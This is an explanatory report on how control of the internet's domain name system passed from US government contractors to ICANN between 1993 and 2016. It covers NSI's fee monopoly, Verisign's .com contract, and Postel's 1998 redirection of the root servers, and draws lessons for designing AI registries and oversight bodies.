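# Lessons from the transfer of internet naming authority for designing AI oversight institutions

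## What is internet naming authority, and what is there to learn from its transfer?

Internet naming authority is the power to decide which names exist on the internet and which computers they point to. The names are kept in the Domain Name System (DNS), a distributed directory that translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address computers use to reach one another. The top level of the DNS is defined in one small file, the root zone. Whoever controls that file controls the list of endings (.com, .org, .uk and so on) under which every other name falls.

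Between 1993 and 2016 this control passed in stages from the US government and its contractors, chiefly the Virginia company Network Solutions (NSI), to a private nonprofit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Private parties formed ICANN at the government's invitation, without a treaty or statute. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the invitation in *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the White Paper, which by its own terms had no force of law. The government then recognized ICANN and supervised it by agreement and contract for almost eighteen years.

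### One lookup, from the root down

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the browser sends the name to a resolver, software that usually runs at the user's internet provider and looks up the address. A resolver with nothing stored in its memory works through the name from right to left, starting with one of the root servers, which hold copies of the root zone. The root server returns the addresses of the servers responsible for .com. The resolver sends the same query to one of those and gets back the addresses of the servers responsible for example.com, one of which supplies the numerical address of www.example.com. *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005), a National Research Council study that Congress ordered, traces the same route for a name under .edu.

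Most lookups skip the upper steps because resolvers keep earlier answers for a period that each zone's administrator sets. A resolver that already has the addresses of the .com servers, for example, starts there. Even so, by 2005 the root servers were handling more than 8 billion queries a day, all using a file of about 78 kilobytes that listed 258 top-level domains.

Engineers built the DNS in the 1980s because its predecessor could not keep up with the network's growth. Every computer on the early network stored a copy of a single list, HOSTS.TXT, and a new machine could wait days for its entry. The National Research Council recounts that the maintainers once released a version that left out the computer that stored the list, so most machines could not find where to download the correction. Under the DNS, each organization keeps the table for its own part of the tree, but there is still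 a single root.

This procedure does not allow for two holders of the same name. The *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), published by a committee of senior internet engineers called the Internet Architecture Board, explains that the software treats the first matching records it finds as valid and cannot detect a rival set. If two organizations each kept their own list for .com, two customers of a bank could type the same name through different providers, and one might reach the bank while the other reached someone else's site. People use context to deal with duplicate names (a taxi driver who hears "Joe's Pizza" assumes the one nearby), but the DNS has no context to use.

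Two authorities could share a domain only if they agreed on a rule for dividing the names, and a common rule would make them a single naming system again. The Board imagined one authority taking the names with an odd number of characters and the other taking those with an even number.

This is a good argument for having exactly one holder of each name and one root, but it does not settle who should hold the root, which people fought over for two decades. It also does not make the holder's position secure. A resolver finds the root only because someone has installed the root servers' addresses on it by hand, and its operator could install different ones. The Internet Architecture Board says that every full resolver delegates the root to the servers "of its choice". Rivals have tried to exploit this. A company named New.net claimed in 2004 to have registered over 100,000 names under its own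 endings, with 175 million potential users, yet the National Research Council found no significant effect on the DNS or on ICANN. Switching to another root is legal and technically easy, but nearly everyone stays with the one everyone else uses because they want names that work everywhere.

### The layers of control

"Control of the DNS" covers several jobs, and accounts of the transfer often run them together.

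Policy means deciding which top-level domains exist, who may run them and on what terms. These decisions involve money, trademark law and national pride.

Most changes to the root zone file are routine, such as listing new addresses when an operator moves its servers. According to IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013), staff check that a request is complete, ask the domain's contacts to confirm it, and run the technical tests twice. Other changes are politically significant, above all a request to transfer a country's domain to a different operator, because someone then has to judge which organization has the better claim.

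For years the US government performed the middle step in this job. According to an NTIA slide deck (2014), ICANN processed each request, NTIA verified that ICANN had followed its procedures, and Verisign, the company that had bought NSI, edited the file. NTIA described its role as clerical and free of judgment about content. It received 47 change requests in November 2014 and answered within a day. Although the work was clerical, nothing entered the file without the agency's authorization.

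A registry keeps the one authoritative database for a top-level domain, and registrars sell names in that domain to the public. NSI did both jobs for .com, .net and .org, and the distinction was new enough that the Department of Commerce (1999) explained it in a letter to the chairman of the House Commerce Committee. The distinction matters because competition works differently at the two levels. Many registrars can sell .com names, so a customer who dislikes one can move to another, but .com can have only one registry, and a customer who dislikes it has to give up the name. Some of those who commented on the government's plans in 1998 concluded that registries were natural monopolies and should operate as a public trust, while others thought it was too early to say. NTIA found merit on both sides and left the matter to the new corporation.

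### The actors

Jon Postel, a computer scientist, began keeping the network's lists as a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles. He continued the work at the University of Southern California, where the Defense Department's research agency paid for it under contract. The job of keeping the central lists of names, numbers and protocol codes became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. In the White Paper, NTIA wrote that IANA "describes a function more than an entity". ICANN took over these tasks, called the IANA functions, after Postel's death.

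The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, took over responsibility for the non-military internet in 1991 and 1992. It invited bids for user services and made three awards. According to *NSF Awards $12 Million for "InterNIC"* (1993), a newsletter report, NSI registered names and numbers, AT&T ran directories and databases, and General Atomics, a research company in San Diego, ran a reference desk and training. At NSF's request, the three companies presented themselves to users as one service, InterNIC.

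NSI ran InterNIC's registration service from the start, though it is often misread as a private company that displaced InterNIC, a public registry. The National Science Foundation's *Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1993) has "INTERNIC Registration Services" in its title. It assigns to NSI the non-military registration work previously done by a Defense Department information center, which NSI was already operating as a subcontractor. NSI's partner General Atomics lost its part in InterNIC after a critical review in December 1994, and the agreement with its other partner, AT&T, expired in March 1998. By then, NSI was the only part of InterNIC that most people saw. The government gave NSI its monopoly by awarding it an agreement that made it the only seller of names in .com, .net and .org.

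NTIA led the government's withdrawal and then supervised the new corporation, ICANN. Founded in October 1998, ICANN makes policy for the top of the DNS and performs the IANA functions. Verisign bought NSI in 2000 and still runs the .com registry. It sold the registrar business and the Network Solutions name in 2003, so the company now called Network Solutions does not maintain the .com database. Verisign also still publishes the root zone, now under a contract with ICANN. Kane, writing as a Verisign executive, says in *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* that ICANN manages the content of the file and Verisign checks, signs and publishes it at least once a day.

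| Layer | 1997 | 2014 | Since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on top-level domains | Postel, on contested authority | ICANN | ICANN |
| Approval of root zone changes | Postel's IANA | ICANN, then NTIA | ICANN, through an affiliate |
| Editing of the root zone file | NSI | Verisign | Verisign |
| Registry for .com | NSI | Verisign | Verisign |
| Registrars for .com | NSI alone | Competing firms | Competing firms |

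The private companies in the lower rows changed less than the politics might suggest. The long dispute was mostly about the top two.

### The transfer in dates

- **January 1993:** NSF's agreement with NSI takes effect.
- **September 1995:** NSF stops paying the full cost of registration and lets NSI charge for names.
- **July 1997:** President Clinton directs the Commerce Department to privatize the DNS.
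- **June 1998:** NTIA issues the White Paper.
- **September 1998:** NSF hands the NSI agreement to the Commerce Department.
- **October 1998:** ICANN's founders incorporate it in California. Postel dies on October 16.
- **November 1998:** The Commerce Department recognizes ICANN.
- **April 1999:** ICANN picks five registrars to test competition with NSI.
- **2000:** The Commerce Department contracts with ICANN for the IANA functions. Verisign buys NSI.
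- **October 2009:** A looser "Affirmation of Commitments" replaces the joint agreement between ICANN and the department. The IANA contract continues.
- **March 2014:** NTIA announces that it intends to give up its role.
- **September 30, 2016:** The IANA contract expires, and US supervision ends.

In the White Paper, NTIA had set September 30, 2000 as the deadline for the government's withdrawal, but the government did not withdraw until exactly sixteen years later.

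### Capture, legitimacy and accountability

All three words appear in the White Paper, and people on every side of the later disputes used them. They need more precise definitions before anyone can use them as standards for ICANN or a body modeled on it.

A public-purpose body is captured when it is steered toward the interests of those it should oversee or serve at arm's length. NTIA wanted a decision process that "protects against capture by a self-interested faction". Influence alone is not capture. Registrars know things about selling names that nobody else knows, and a body that never agreed with them would be a bad one. Testing for capture therefore means examining decisions in which a well-placed group wanted one thing and the body's stated purpose called for another, and checking whether the group usually got its way because of its seats, its money or its hold on information.

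A body has legitimacy when people accept, for good reason, that it has the right to decide. The reason can be lawful authority, meaning that someone with the power to delegate the job did so. It can be participation, which NTIA stressed when it wrote that the new board should draw its legitimacy from the involvement of "key stakeholders". Or it can be results, meaning that the system works and people rely on it. We can test a body's legitimacy by asking what reason it can give those who lost a decision to comply anyway, and which of these grounds that reason rests on. A body that keeps changing its answer probably has a weak claim on all three.

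Accountability is a duty to answer for decisions to someone able to impose a consequence. Consultation and publishing minutes are useful, but neither meets this definition. Testing for accountability means identifying who can demand an answer, what the penalty is, and whether anyone has ever imposed it. For example, in one early exchange, several commenters asked the government to give the new corporation full immunity from antitrust law. Others replied that the threat of lawsuits would guard against abuse. NTIA refused the immunity and told the corporation to expect to be sued.

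A body can do well on one test and badly on another, as the operators of the root servers did. In 2005 twelve organizations, including universities, companies and parts of the US military, ran the thirteen servers. No formal process had selected them, and they charged users nothing. During an attack in October 2002, eight of the servers became unreachable from parts of the internet for an hour or more, but the other five carried the traffic without visible trouble. Judged by results, the operators had an excellent claim to their role. Yet the National Research Council found that no organization was responsible for removing an operator that failed, and that there was no procedure for choosing its replacement. It added that not everyone thought formal oversight desirable. That objection is fair for a dozen engineering teams copying a file whose contents others decide, but much weaker for a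 body that decides the contents.

AI policy makers look at this history because several of their proposals raise similar problems. An AI registry is an official list of models, systems or agents and those responsible for them, and someone has to decide what must be listed and who may read it. An evaluation body tests models or audits a developer's safety practices from outside, and its verdicts gain force when a government or large customer requires a favorable one as a condition of use. An international institution for AI would first have to decide who takes part. In each case, much of the expertise is in private hands, often those of the companies under scrutiny, and the decisions would bind or endanger people who had no part in making them.

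## How did a government contractor come to hold a monopoly over domain names?

NSI's monopoly grew out of a small research-support contract. When NSF signed its cooperative agreement with the company, effective January 1993, it expected to spend about $4.2 million on registration over almost six years. Seven years later, at the peak of the dot-com boom, Verisign agreed to buy NSI for stock worth about $21 billion. The boom inflated some of that price, but the rest depended on a few contract terms that cost almost nothing when NSF agreed to them and became very valuable once millions of people wanted domain names.

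### The agreement of 1993

Under the cost-plus-fixed-fee award, the National Science Foundation repaid Network Solutions' allowable costs and added a set sum as profit. The award's cover gives an estimated total of $4,219,339 (Article 8 has $5,219,339) and an expiry date of September 30, 1998. In its annual report for 1998, Network Solutions put the initial fee at 8%, which comes to roughly $300,000 over the whole term on a contract of this size. A company on these terms gains little from registering more names, because the government covers the added costs but the fee stays the same.

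Registrants paid nothing, and under Article 3, NSI could not introduce or change a user fee without the express approval of NSF's program official. Under Article 15, any approved fees would go first to the cost of collecting them, then toward the expenses NSI was charging to NSF, and then toward those of its partners, AT&T and General Atomics. Fees would have reduced the government's bill, and NSI had no claim to a surplus.

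The agreement also made NSI the sole supplier for the term, because NSF expected to obtain "all registration services required" under it. This exclusivity had little commercial value while the service was free. NSF could in principle switch to another supplier when the project ended, since it could ask for a copy of all software and data, documented well enough for a competent outsider to repeat the work. The performance standards were weaker. They set turnaround times for blocks of network numbers (three working days for the smallest class) but none for domain names.

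Volume soon strained the budget. NSF added $1,258,457 in January 1995 and $1,948,632 in May, according to *Developing a broader view* (Fleming, 1997), a chronology that a critic of NSI posted to a mailing list for network operators. With the first allotment of $1,162,245, the total came to about $4.37 million, more than the cover's estimate for the full term, with over three years still to run. Fleming also quotes the outside panel that reviewed InterNIC in December 1994. The panel found NSF's staff "overextended" by monitoring two large projects at once and advised the agency to bring in outside experts on a continuing basis. It also recommended that NSI start charging for .com names, and NSF acted on that within nine months.

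### Fifty dollars a year

The National Science Foundation's *Cooperative Agreement No. NCR-9218742 Amendment No. 04* (1995) set the new terms. From September 14, 1995, NSI charged $50 a year for each name, with new registrants paying $100 for the first two years. NSF covered the fees for .edu and, for the time being, .gov. NSI kept 70% of the fees as payment for its services, and the other 30% went into an interest-bearing account for the "Intellectual Infrastructure" of the internet. The amendment removed the old Article 15, which would have put fee income toward project costs.

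The amendment tied NSI's pay to the number of names instead of to its costs. At first, the fee was about right as a replacement for the government's payments. NSI had 37,000 names registered at the end of 1994, and $35 on each would have brought in about $1.3 million a year, close to what NSF had added to the budget in January 1995. But the fee stayed the same while the number of names grew ninety-fold. On the 3.36 million names registered by the end of 1998, $35 each comes to nearly $118 million a year.

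| Year | Net new names | Names at year end | Total revenue | Revenue from registration | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 24,000 | 37,000 | $5.0 million | not separate | −$1.0 million |
| 1995 | 141,000 | 177,000 | $6.5 million | not separate | −$2.8 million |
| 1996 | 489,000 | 627,000 | $18.9 million | $11.2 million | −$1.6 million |
| 1997 | 960,000 | 1,541,000 | $45.3 million | $38.8 million | $4.2 million |
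| 1998 | 1,911,000 | 3,362,000 | $93.7 million | $85.7 million | $11.2 million |

These figures all come from Network Solutions' annual report. Total revenue includes a consulting business that built and secured networks, largely for one bank, and brought in $7.7 million of the $18.9 million in 1996. Revenue from names also lags behind the cash received, because customers owed two years' fees at the start and NSI counted the money as revenue gradually over that period. By the end of 1998 it had $129.2 million on its books for service it had yet to provide. Its net interest income that year, some of it from the proceeds of a share offering, was $6.3 million, more than NSF had expected to spend on the whole agreement.

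A rent, in economics, is income beyond what a supplier needs to keep doing the work. NSI's direct costs fell from 78% of revenue in 1996 to 41% in 1998. Even if all of its direct costs in 1998, including consulting, are assigned to domain names, they come to about $16 for each name on its books, against $35 of income. NSI reported a modest profit because it spent much of the difference on overheads, which tripled in 1998 to $37.1 million. Marketing, including television advertising, made up the largest part of the increase, although nobody else could sell the names until the following spring.

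NSF could have stopped this. Under Amendment 4, NSI needed approval for any change in the fee, and both the fee and the 70/30 split could be adjusted in each year's program plan. NSF left both alone until 1998. This default favored NSI, because the fee stayed the same unless someone acted. NSF's staff were already stretched in 1994, and the agency was probably reluctant to reopen a program that no longer cost it money.

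Shortly before the fee came in, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an employee-owned research and engineering contractor, bought NSI on March 10, 1995, for about $4.7 million. The amendments contain no sign that SAIC obtained the fee by pressure, although the timing looks suspicious. The review panel had recommended fees three months earlier, so a buyer could have expected them without having inside influence. According to Network Solutions' *Form 10-K* (2000), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, SAIC still held about 23% of the company in March 2000, after a public offering in 1997. At the market price that month, the stake was worth nearly $4 billion.

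### The fund nobody could spend

The 30% share grew as quickly as NSI's own. According to Fleming, its balance rose from $8.5 million at the end of October 1996 to $12.7 million two months later. Amendment 4 left NSI to decide how "the Internet communities" would help direct the spending, but NSI never settled the question. In the National Science Foundation's *Amendment 9 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government*, signed in March 1998, the parties acknowledged that there was still no final decision. The only withdrawal by then was $23 million, which had gone to NSF under an appropriations act.

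A group of registrants sued, and in *Thomas v. Network Solutions* a federal judge in Washington froze the fund in February 1998. In April he ruled that the 30% was a tax because it raised money for general public purposes and did not pay for registration. Congress had never authorized such a tax, but within weeks it did so retroactively. An appeals court upheld the retroactive authorization in 1999, and the registrants recovered nothing.

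NSF and NSI ended the charge through Amendment 9, which they signed on March 12, after the freeze but before the April ruling that popular accounts credit. They cited a Commerce Department draft calling for the fund to end. From April 1 the yearly fee dropped from $50 to $35, all of which went to NSI, and NSI told its shareholders that the change did not affect its revenue on each name. The lawsuit and the reform both dealt only with the part of the fee that went to the public and left NSI's share, which included its monopoly rent, unchanged.

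Altogether NSI passed $62.3 million from the fund, with interest, to NSF.

### Two attempts to get around NSI

AlterNIC, which Eugene Kashpureff and two partners founded in 1995, competed with NSI by running its own root servers instead of using the official root. It offered names under endings such as .sex and .biz (unrelated to today's .biz) for $24 a year, less than half of NSI's price. But few people could reach an AlterNIC name, so NSI kept its hold regardless of how well or cheaply it served its customers.

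In July 1997 Kashpureff, in protest, redirected people looking for InterNIC's website to AlterNIC's for three days, and did so again later that month. He exploited a flaw in much of the DNS software then in use, which accepted and stored records it had not requested, so an attacker could plant a false address in a resolver's memory. NSI sued him and settled. Canadian police arrested him in Toronto in October on American charges, and he received a $100 fine and two years' probation.

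The other way was to demand entry to the official root. PGMedia, a New York company that traded as Name.Space, had several hundred endings it wanted to sell, and in March 1997 it asked NSI to add them to the root zone. NSI answered that it needed authority from Postel's IANA, which replied that it had no authority over NSI's operations. NSI then asked NSF, which told it to add no new endings. By then PGMedia had sued under antitrust law, arguing that NSI was using its control of an essential facility to keep out competitors.

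PGMedia lost twice, for different reasons. The trial court held that NSI shared the government's immunity because it was acting as an instrument of the government. In *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York reached the same result on much narrower grounds. It held that NSI was immune for refusing the new endings because its agreement and the government's policy had compelled the refusal. The court declined to give contractors blanket immunity, since that might shield NSI and its successors from liability for future anticompetitive conduct. NSF, as a federal agency, was not subject to the antitrust laws.

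This is sound law, because a contractor should not have to pay damages for obeying its client. But two of the three bodies PGMedia had gone to said they had no power to decide, and the suit could not reach the third, which did decide. The ruling also meant that an antitrust court could not open the market while the government wanted it closed.

### The settlement of 1999

In late 1997, Washington Technology's *SAIC Won't Let Go of Network Solutions* (1997) reported that NSF would not renew the exclusive contract when it ran out in six months, and that registration would become a competitive business. But the agreement continued through a series of extensions. Its terms allowed for six extra months. The Commerce Department took it over in September 1998 and in October extended it to September 2000, while the newly founded ICANN was getting established.

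In an interview in Xconomy's *The Untold Story of SAIC, Network Solutions* (2009), SAIC's founder, J. Robert Beyster, conceded that "no one could deny that it was a monopoly." He recalled that after months of negotiation with the government, the company "gave up the registrar part of the business" and kept the registry. In fact, NSI lost only its exclusive right to sell names and remained the largest seller.

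The bargaining positions explain a good deal of the outcome. NSI had the database, the software and the staff who ran both, and for much of 1999 it refused to recognize ICANN's authority. ICANN was a year old and short of money. Under the agreements that NSI, ICANN and the Commerce Department signed on November 10, 1999, as Network Solutions set them out for investors:

- Any registrar with ICANN's accreditation could sell .com, .net and .org names. NSI took accreditation too, and every registrar could set its own retail price.
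- NSI, as registry, charged each registrar, its own retail arm included, $6 per name per year.
- NSI kept the registry until November 2003, or until November 2007 if it separated the ownership of registry and registrar by May 2001.
- NSI agreed to follow policies that ICANN had adopted by consensus.

NSI also prepaid ICANN $1.25 million, according to InternetNews' *Players Finally Strike Domain Deal* (1999).

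The deal split a $35 product into wholesale and retail parts. Registrars could now compete over the $29 between the wholesale price and NSI's retail price, and by March 2000, 34 accredited registrars in 12 countries were active. This was a real and lasting gain. The $6 wholesale price remained a monopoly price, set by negotiation rather than bidding. NSI could afford to give up its exclusive retail business because the market was growing so fast. E-Commerce Times reported that NSI registered 1.3 million new names in the third quarter of 1999, up from 507,000 a year before.

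### Verisign's contract and the price of .com

Verisign, then a seller of security certificates for websites, announced its purchase of NSI on March 7, 2000, four months after the settlement. It renegotiated instead of separating NSI's two businesses by the 2001 deadline, and ICANN let it keep both and run .com until 2007. In return, Verisign gave up .org and agreed to let .net go out to bid.

The .com contract took its present form in 2006, when ICANN and Verisign settled a lawsuit that Verisign had brought. Its two central terms are presumptive renewal and a price cap. Under presumptive renewal, the contract renews when it expires unless an arbitrator or court finds that Verisign has seriously breached certain core obligations and Verisign then fails to fix the breach. Rivals therefore have no opportunity to bid for the work, even at half the price. The price cap let Verisign raise its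 fee by up to 7% in four of every six years.

The Commerce Department had a say over .com prices because the old cooperative agreement with NSI, much amended, was still in force with Verisign. In 2012, after ICANN had approved a renewal that kept the 7% increases, the department removed them and froze the price at $7.85. In October 2018, under a new administration, the department agreed to Amendment 35, which restored increases of up to 7% in the last four years of each six-year period. It reasoned that .com now had more competition from other domain endings and from social media. In 2024 the department told Verisign it was concerned about prices, but the agreement renewed that November with the cap unchanged. Murphy (2026), in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*, writes that the department had evidently wanted lower prices and that Verisign had responded by asking why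 nobody regulated the registrars. The department was in a weak position because it could not change the terms without Verisign's consent, and withdrawing from the agreement would have ended its say over the price.

Verisign (2026) announced in April that the wholesale fee would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 on November 1, 2026, and that increase has now taken effect. Murphy notes that it is the full 7% and the first increase announced in two years, because the contract rules out increases in the first two years of each term. *Verisign's DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations (2026)* lists 166.6 million .com names at the end of June. For that many names, the extra 71 cents comes to about $118 million a year, as much as the full $35 fee would have raised on every name NSI had at the end of 1998.

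The price has not risen faster than inflation. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so $10.97 today buys no more than $6 did then. But the price is high relative to Verisign's costs. In the first quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $429 million and operating income of $294 million, a margin of 68%. Its total operating costs, annualized, were about $3 for each of the 176.1 million .com and .net names it then served. Because the cost per name keeps falling, even a price that only keeps up with inflation is generous to Verisign.

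The .net domain did go out to bid, which provides a better test than cost accounting. Verisign won the contest in 2005, and its fee under the new agreement fell from $6 to $4.25, including 75 cents for ICANN. Verisign was running much the same systems but accepted almost a third less when it had to compete. This was a single contest for a domain much smaller than .com, but the result is the closest thing to a market price for this work.

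### Capture or a bad contract?

In NSI's defense, it took on a service for researchers and within a few years was running one for world commerce. It lost money in 1995 and 1996 and had to build a billing operation from nothing. It deactivated about 31% of the names registered between September 1995 and December 1998 for nonpayment, often because speculators had registered names in bulk. NSF gave the written approval that the fee required. But in July 1997 an NSI operator released a corrupted file for .com and .net despite automatic warnings, and many sites were unreachable for hours. Even so, the system survived growth that could have broken it, and Verisign now claims more than 28 years of 100% availability for .com and .net lookups.

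Most of this is true, and it justifies paying NSI well in 1996, but not charging the same $35 in 1998, when direct costs had fallen to two-fifths of revenue, or awarding the registry contract without competing bids since then. The transfer of .org also contradicts the argument that only the incumbent could run such a system safely. After Verisign gave up .org, some 2.6 million names kept working when they moved to a new registry in 2003.

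The 1995 fee was a case of poor contract design, followed by poor supervision. NSF set a price per name without linking it to cost, let that price stand unless someone objected, and planned no new competition for the work. This was not capture, because the fee served NSF's aim to stop paying for commercial registrations as well as NSI's wish to charge for them, and NSF kept every power it needed to correct the price.

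The later episodes are closer to capture. In 1999 the stated purpose was competition, but NSI kept the registry without a tender because replacing it looked dangerous. The strongest evidence of capture in the record is from 2006, when ICANN granted near-permanent tenure to a company that was suing it and whose fees helped fund it. But a thoroughly captured government would not have cut the price from $35 to $6 in 1999 or frozen it in 2012.

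Both the contract and capture explain the monopoly, but the contract came first and the capture grew out of it. NSF, the Commerce Department under presidents of both parties, and ICANN had different members, budgets and politics, yet each left .com with the same company. If seats or lobbying were the main cause, a change of decision-maker should have changed the result at least once. Throughout, that company had the working database and nobody had prepared a successor. Officials could bargain with it over price, sometimes effectively, but they could not credibly threaten to replace it. The 1993 agreement had given NSF a basis for such a threat, the right to a documented copy of the software and data. Replacing the company would have been easiest in 1995, when there were fewer than 200,000 names to move.

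## Who had the right to decide who would govern the names?

While NSI collected its fees, there was a separate dispute over who could change the root zone and who could transfer it to somebody else. Congress had never legislated on the subject and no treaty covered it, according to *Department of Commerce* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. So the contenders based their claims on other grounds, such as long practice, money or possession of the machines.

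### The rival claims

Postel's claim rested on practice, because engineers had been sending him requests since the 1970s. In a 1994 memo on how he assigned domains, he described IANA as "the overall authority" for names and addresses. Mayo (1998) argued in *DNS*, a post to an Australian mailing list, that this authority "comes from below" and not from the small sums the Defense Department paid.

The claim that authority came from the internet community was weak because nobody could say what the community had agreed to. In *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, a legal history and critique, University of Miami law professor Froomkin (2000) notes that Postel also claimed a charter from the Internet Society, which was younger than IANA and had never issued one. In April 1997, when PGMedia demanded new top-level domains, IANA replied that it could not create any without a consensus of the internet community.

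The US government had paid both Postel and NSI. NSF called government authority over internet addresses "a matter of historical fact". Paying for research does not normally make the payer the owner of what results, but the contracts did allow officials to give Postel and NSI instructions.

NSI ran the "A" server, from which the other root servers copied the root zone file, and it held the .com database. It later claimed that once its agreement ended, it could run its domains without government supervision. The Department of Commerce flatly denied this.

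Trademark owners could make it hard for anyone to add top-level domains to the root, although they did not want to run it themselves. Each new domain was another place where a stranger could register a company's brand. NSI already let a trademark owner have an identical domain name frozen. It invoked that policy 166 times in the last five months of 1995 and 905 times in 1997, according to figures GAO cites. Postel had wanted to create 150 new top-level domains in a single year, but trademarks came to dominate the discussion and the plan never won enough support.

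Postel wanted IANA's home outside the government to be the Internet Society, a membership organization founded by internet engineers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telephone networks and radio, could offer a standing with foreign governments that the engineers lacked. Those governments, especially the European Union, had begun to ask why one country should control something their economies would depend on.

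### The International Ad Hoc Committee

In late 1996 the Internet Society and IANA brought most of these groups together in an International Ad Hoc Committee. NSI had no seat on the committee, whose eleven members were an NSF official and people from engineering bodies, the ITU, the UN's intellectual property agency and the trademark bar.

The committee published a draft in December and completed the final agreement, called the Generic Top Level Domain Memorandum of Understanding (gTLD-MoU), the following spring. It provided for seven new domain endings, including .firm, .web and .info. A single registry would hold all seven, and a Swiss-based consortium of competing registrars would run it on a nonprofit basis. Trademark owners would get a procedure for disputes. Any organization could sign the agreement, and about 226 did.

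The committee's plan was better designed than what the government had. It separated the registry from the registrars two years before the 1999 settlement did so for .com, and ICANN's rules later included both that separation and the trademark procedure. But only NSI could add the seven endings to the root, and NSF's order of June 25, 1997, which had stopped PGMedia, stopped the committee's endings too. An NSF official had sat on the committee, but that had not amounted to federal consent. A week after the order, President Clinton gave the matter to the Commerce Department.

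The signatures were also weaker evidence of legitimacy than one might assume from their number, because an open list includes only organizations that like a plan, not those that dislike it or have never heard of it. The committee could show broad support, but it could not tell opponents why 226 self-selected organizations should bind the rest.

### Postel redirects the root servers

On January 28, 1998, two days before the government released its own plan, Postel emailed operators of the root servers and asked them to copy the root zone from an IANA machine at the University of Southern California. Until then they had all copied it from NSI's "A" server in Virginia. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, reproduces the message, in which Postel called the change a "small step" toward the day when IANA would edit and publish the root itself.

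The two files were identical, so internet users noticed nothing, but the operators were now copying Postel's file instead of NSI's. If the arrangement had lasted, Postel could have added a top-level domain on his own machine, and the servers copying from it would have published it even if NSI or NSF objected.

Accounts differ on how many servers followed. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) says Postel wrote to eight of the twelve operating organizations and all eight complied. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five of the twelve other servers followed. Froomkin writes that Postel approached only servers that neither NSI nor the government controlled, and that most of them switched.

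The redirection lasted six days. Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge of the policy review, telephoned Postel and told him to reverse it. Magaziner was later quoted as having warned that the redirection could lead to criminal charges, although Froomkin could not work out under what statute. In public, however, Magaziner told reporters that IANA was within its rights to run such a test. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) preserves a press report in which Becky Burr, the Commerce official working on the policy, said, "We're very concerned," and complained that nobody had consulted the government. On February 3, Postel told the operators that the "test" was complete and that they should return to NSI's server.

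People still dispute whether Postel's move of the root was a test. The word does not appear in the January 28 message, and Magaziner told Simon in a taped interview that Postel had suggested it on the telephone as a way to save face. Carpenter (2025), an engineer, writes in the recollection *Jon Postel's papers* that Postel "was not the man to make power plays" and wanted to show that moving the root was simple as long as the operators trusted the person asking. Others close to the events remember the move as a precaution against NSI, which might have refused to enter the committee's seven endings or acted on its own. Simon asked for documents showing that such a threat was urgent that week and had seen none.

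Whatever Postel's motive, the episode is good evidence that his authority among engineers was real, because several independent organizations moved the root at his request with no legal duty to do so. He gave way after a telephone call. The government and its contractors ran seven of the twelve other root servers when Froomkin counted in 2000, so holding out would probably have meant two rival roots, the outcome engineers feared most.

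The episode doesn't show how many operators would have followed Postel in publishing a new domain that the government had forbidden. Because the data never changed, no operator had to give anything up to side with Postel or the government.

### The Green Paper and the White Paper

On January 30, the government posted its own plan online, known as the Green Paper. NTIA's *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), as it was formally titled, was a proposed federal regulation. A private nonprofit would take over management of the DNS, but the government would first make several of the contested decisions itself. The government received more than 650 comments, totaling about 2,000 pages. According to *Testimony of J. Beckwith Burr*, they showed nearly unanimous support for a new private corporation. Froomkin stresses the opposition, which was strong enough to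 make NTIA drop the regulation. Both accounts can be right, since people can agree that a body should exist but disagree about who should control it.

The White Paper followed in June.

| | Green Paper | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Proposed regulation | Statement of policy, binding on nobody |
| New top-level domains | Government adds up to five | New corporation decides |
| Design of the corporation | Government sets specific requirements | Private parties design it, with government guidance |

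The change of form had a legal advantage. An agency needs authority from Congress to issue a binding regulation, and NTIA had little. It had cited the Commerce Department's general mission to promote commerce and its own powers to study telecommunications, coordinate policy and make recommendations. Froomkin argues that a license to act as a think tank does not extend to regulating the DNS. A policy statement avoided the problem because it formally decided nothing, which also left very little to challenge in court.

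NTIA kept four principles from the first paper to the second:

- **Stability.** Keeping the internet running came first, and the new system was not to create competing roots.
- **Competition.** Markets should drive the management of names wherever they could.
- **Private, bottom-up coordination.** A private process would be more flexible than a government one and should reflect the way the internet had grown.
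- **Representation.** The new body should reflect the variety of internet users and their countries, with international participation in its decisions.

Stability and representation conflict, because stability favors leaving the root with the people already running it, while representation means bringing in people who have never worked on it. NTIA gave stability priority but did not say how much representation was worth giving up for it.

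The paper addressed some of what the new body should decide, although NTIA described it at the release as being about how the body would make decisions. NTIA wrote that it expected the corporation to make registrants' contact details public and to send cybersquatting cases (disputes over names registered to exploit someone else's trademark) to arbitration. It also listed the interest groups that should share the board. Anyone who wanted the government's recognition therefore had a fairly detailed specification to work from.

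### An open forum and a closed draft

Two efforts to build the corporation proceeded in parallel that summer. NSI and others started the International Forum on the White Paper, which held public meetings in Reston, Virginia, and in Geneva, Singapore and Buenos Aires. Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims of the firm Jones Day, wrote bylaws in private. The forum's participants planned a final meeting to bring their work together, but it never took place. Froomkin remarks that people variously described the forum's end as a collapse, sabotage or an end run.

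Postel sent ICANN's papers to the Commerce Department on October 2. The department also received four rival proposals, two of them from groups that had formed after the forum's last meeting fell through. It posted all five for ten days of comment. One expert told GAO he had been led to believe that rival drafters would have to agree with each other. Another thought the department had picked Postel's group in advance. GAO accepted that the department might have led people to expect a more open process than they got, because it had begun with a formal rulemaking.

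The department said in its defense that it had balanced openness against speed. It claimed only that ICANN was the best partner available, not that ICANN's plan reflected a consensus. This was candid, but it fit poorly with a policy of bottom-up coordination.

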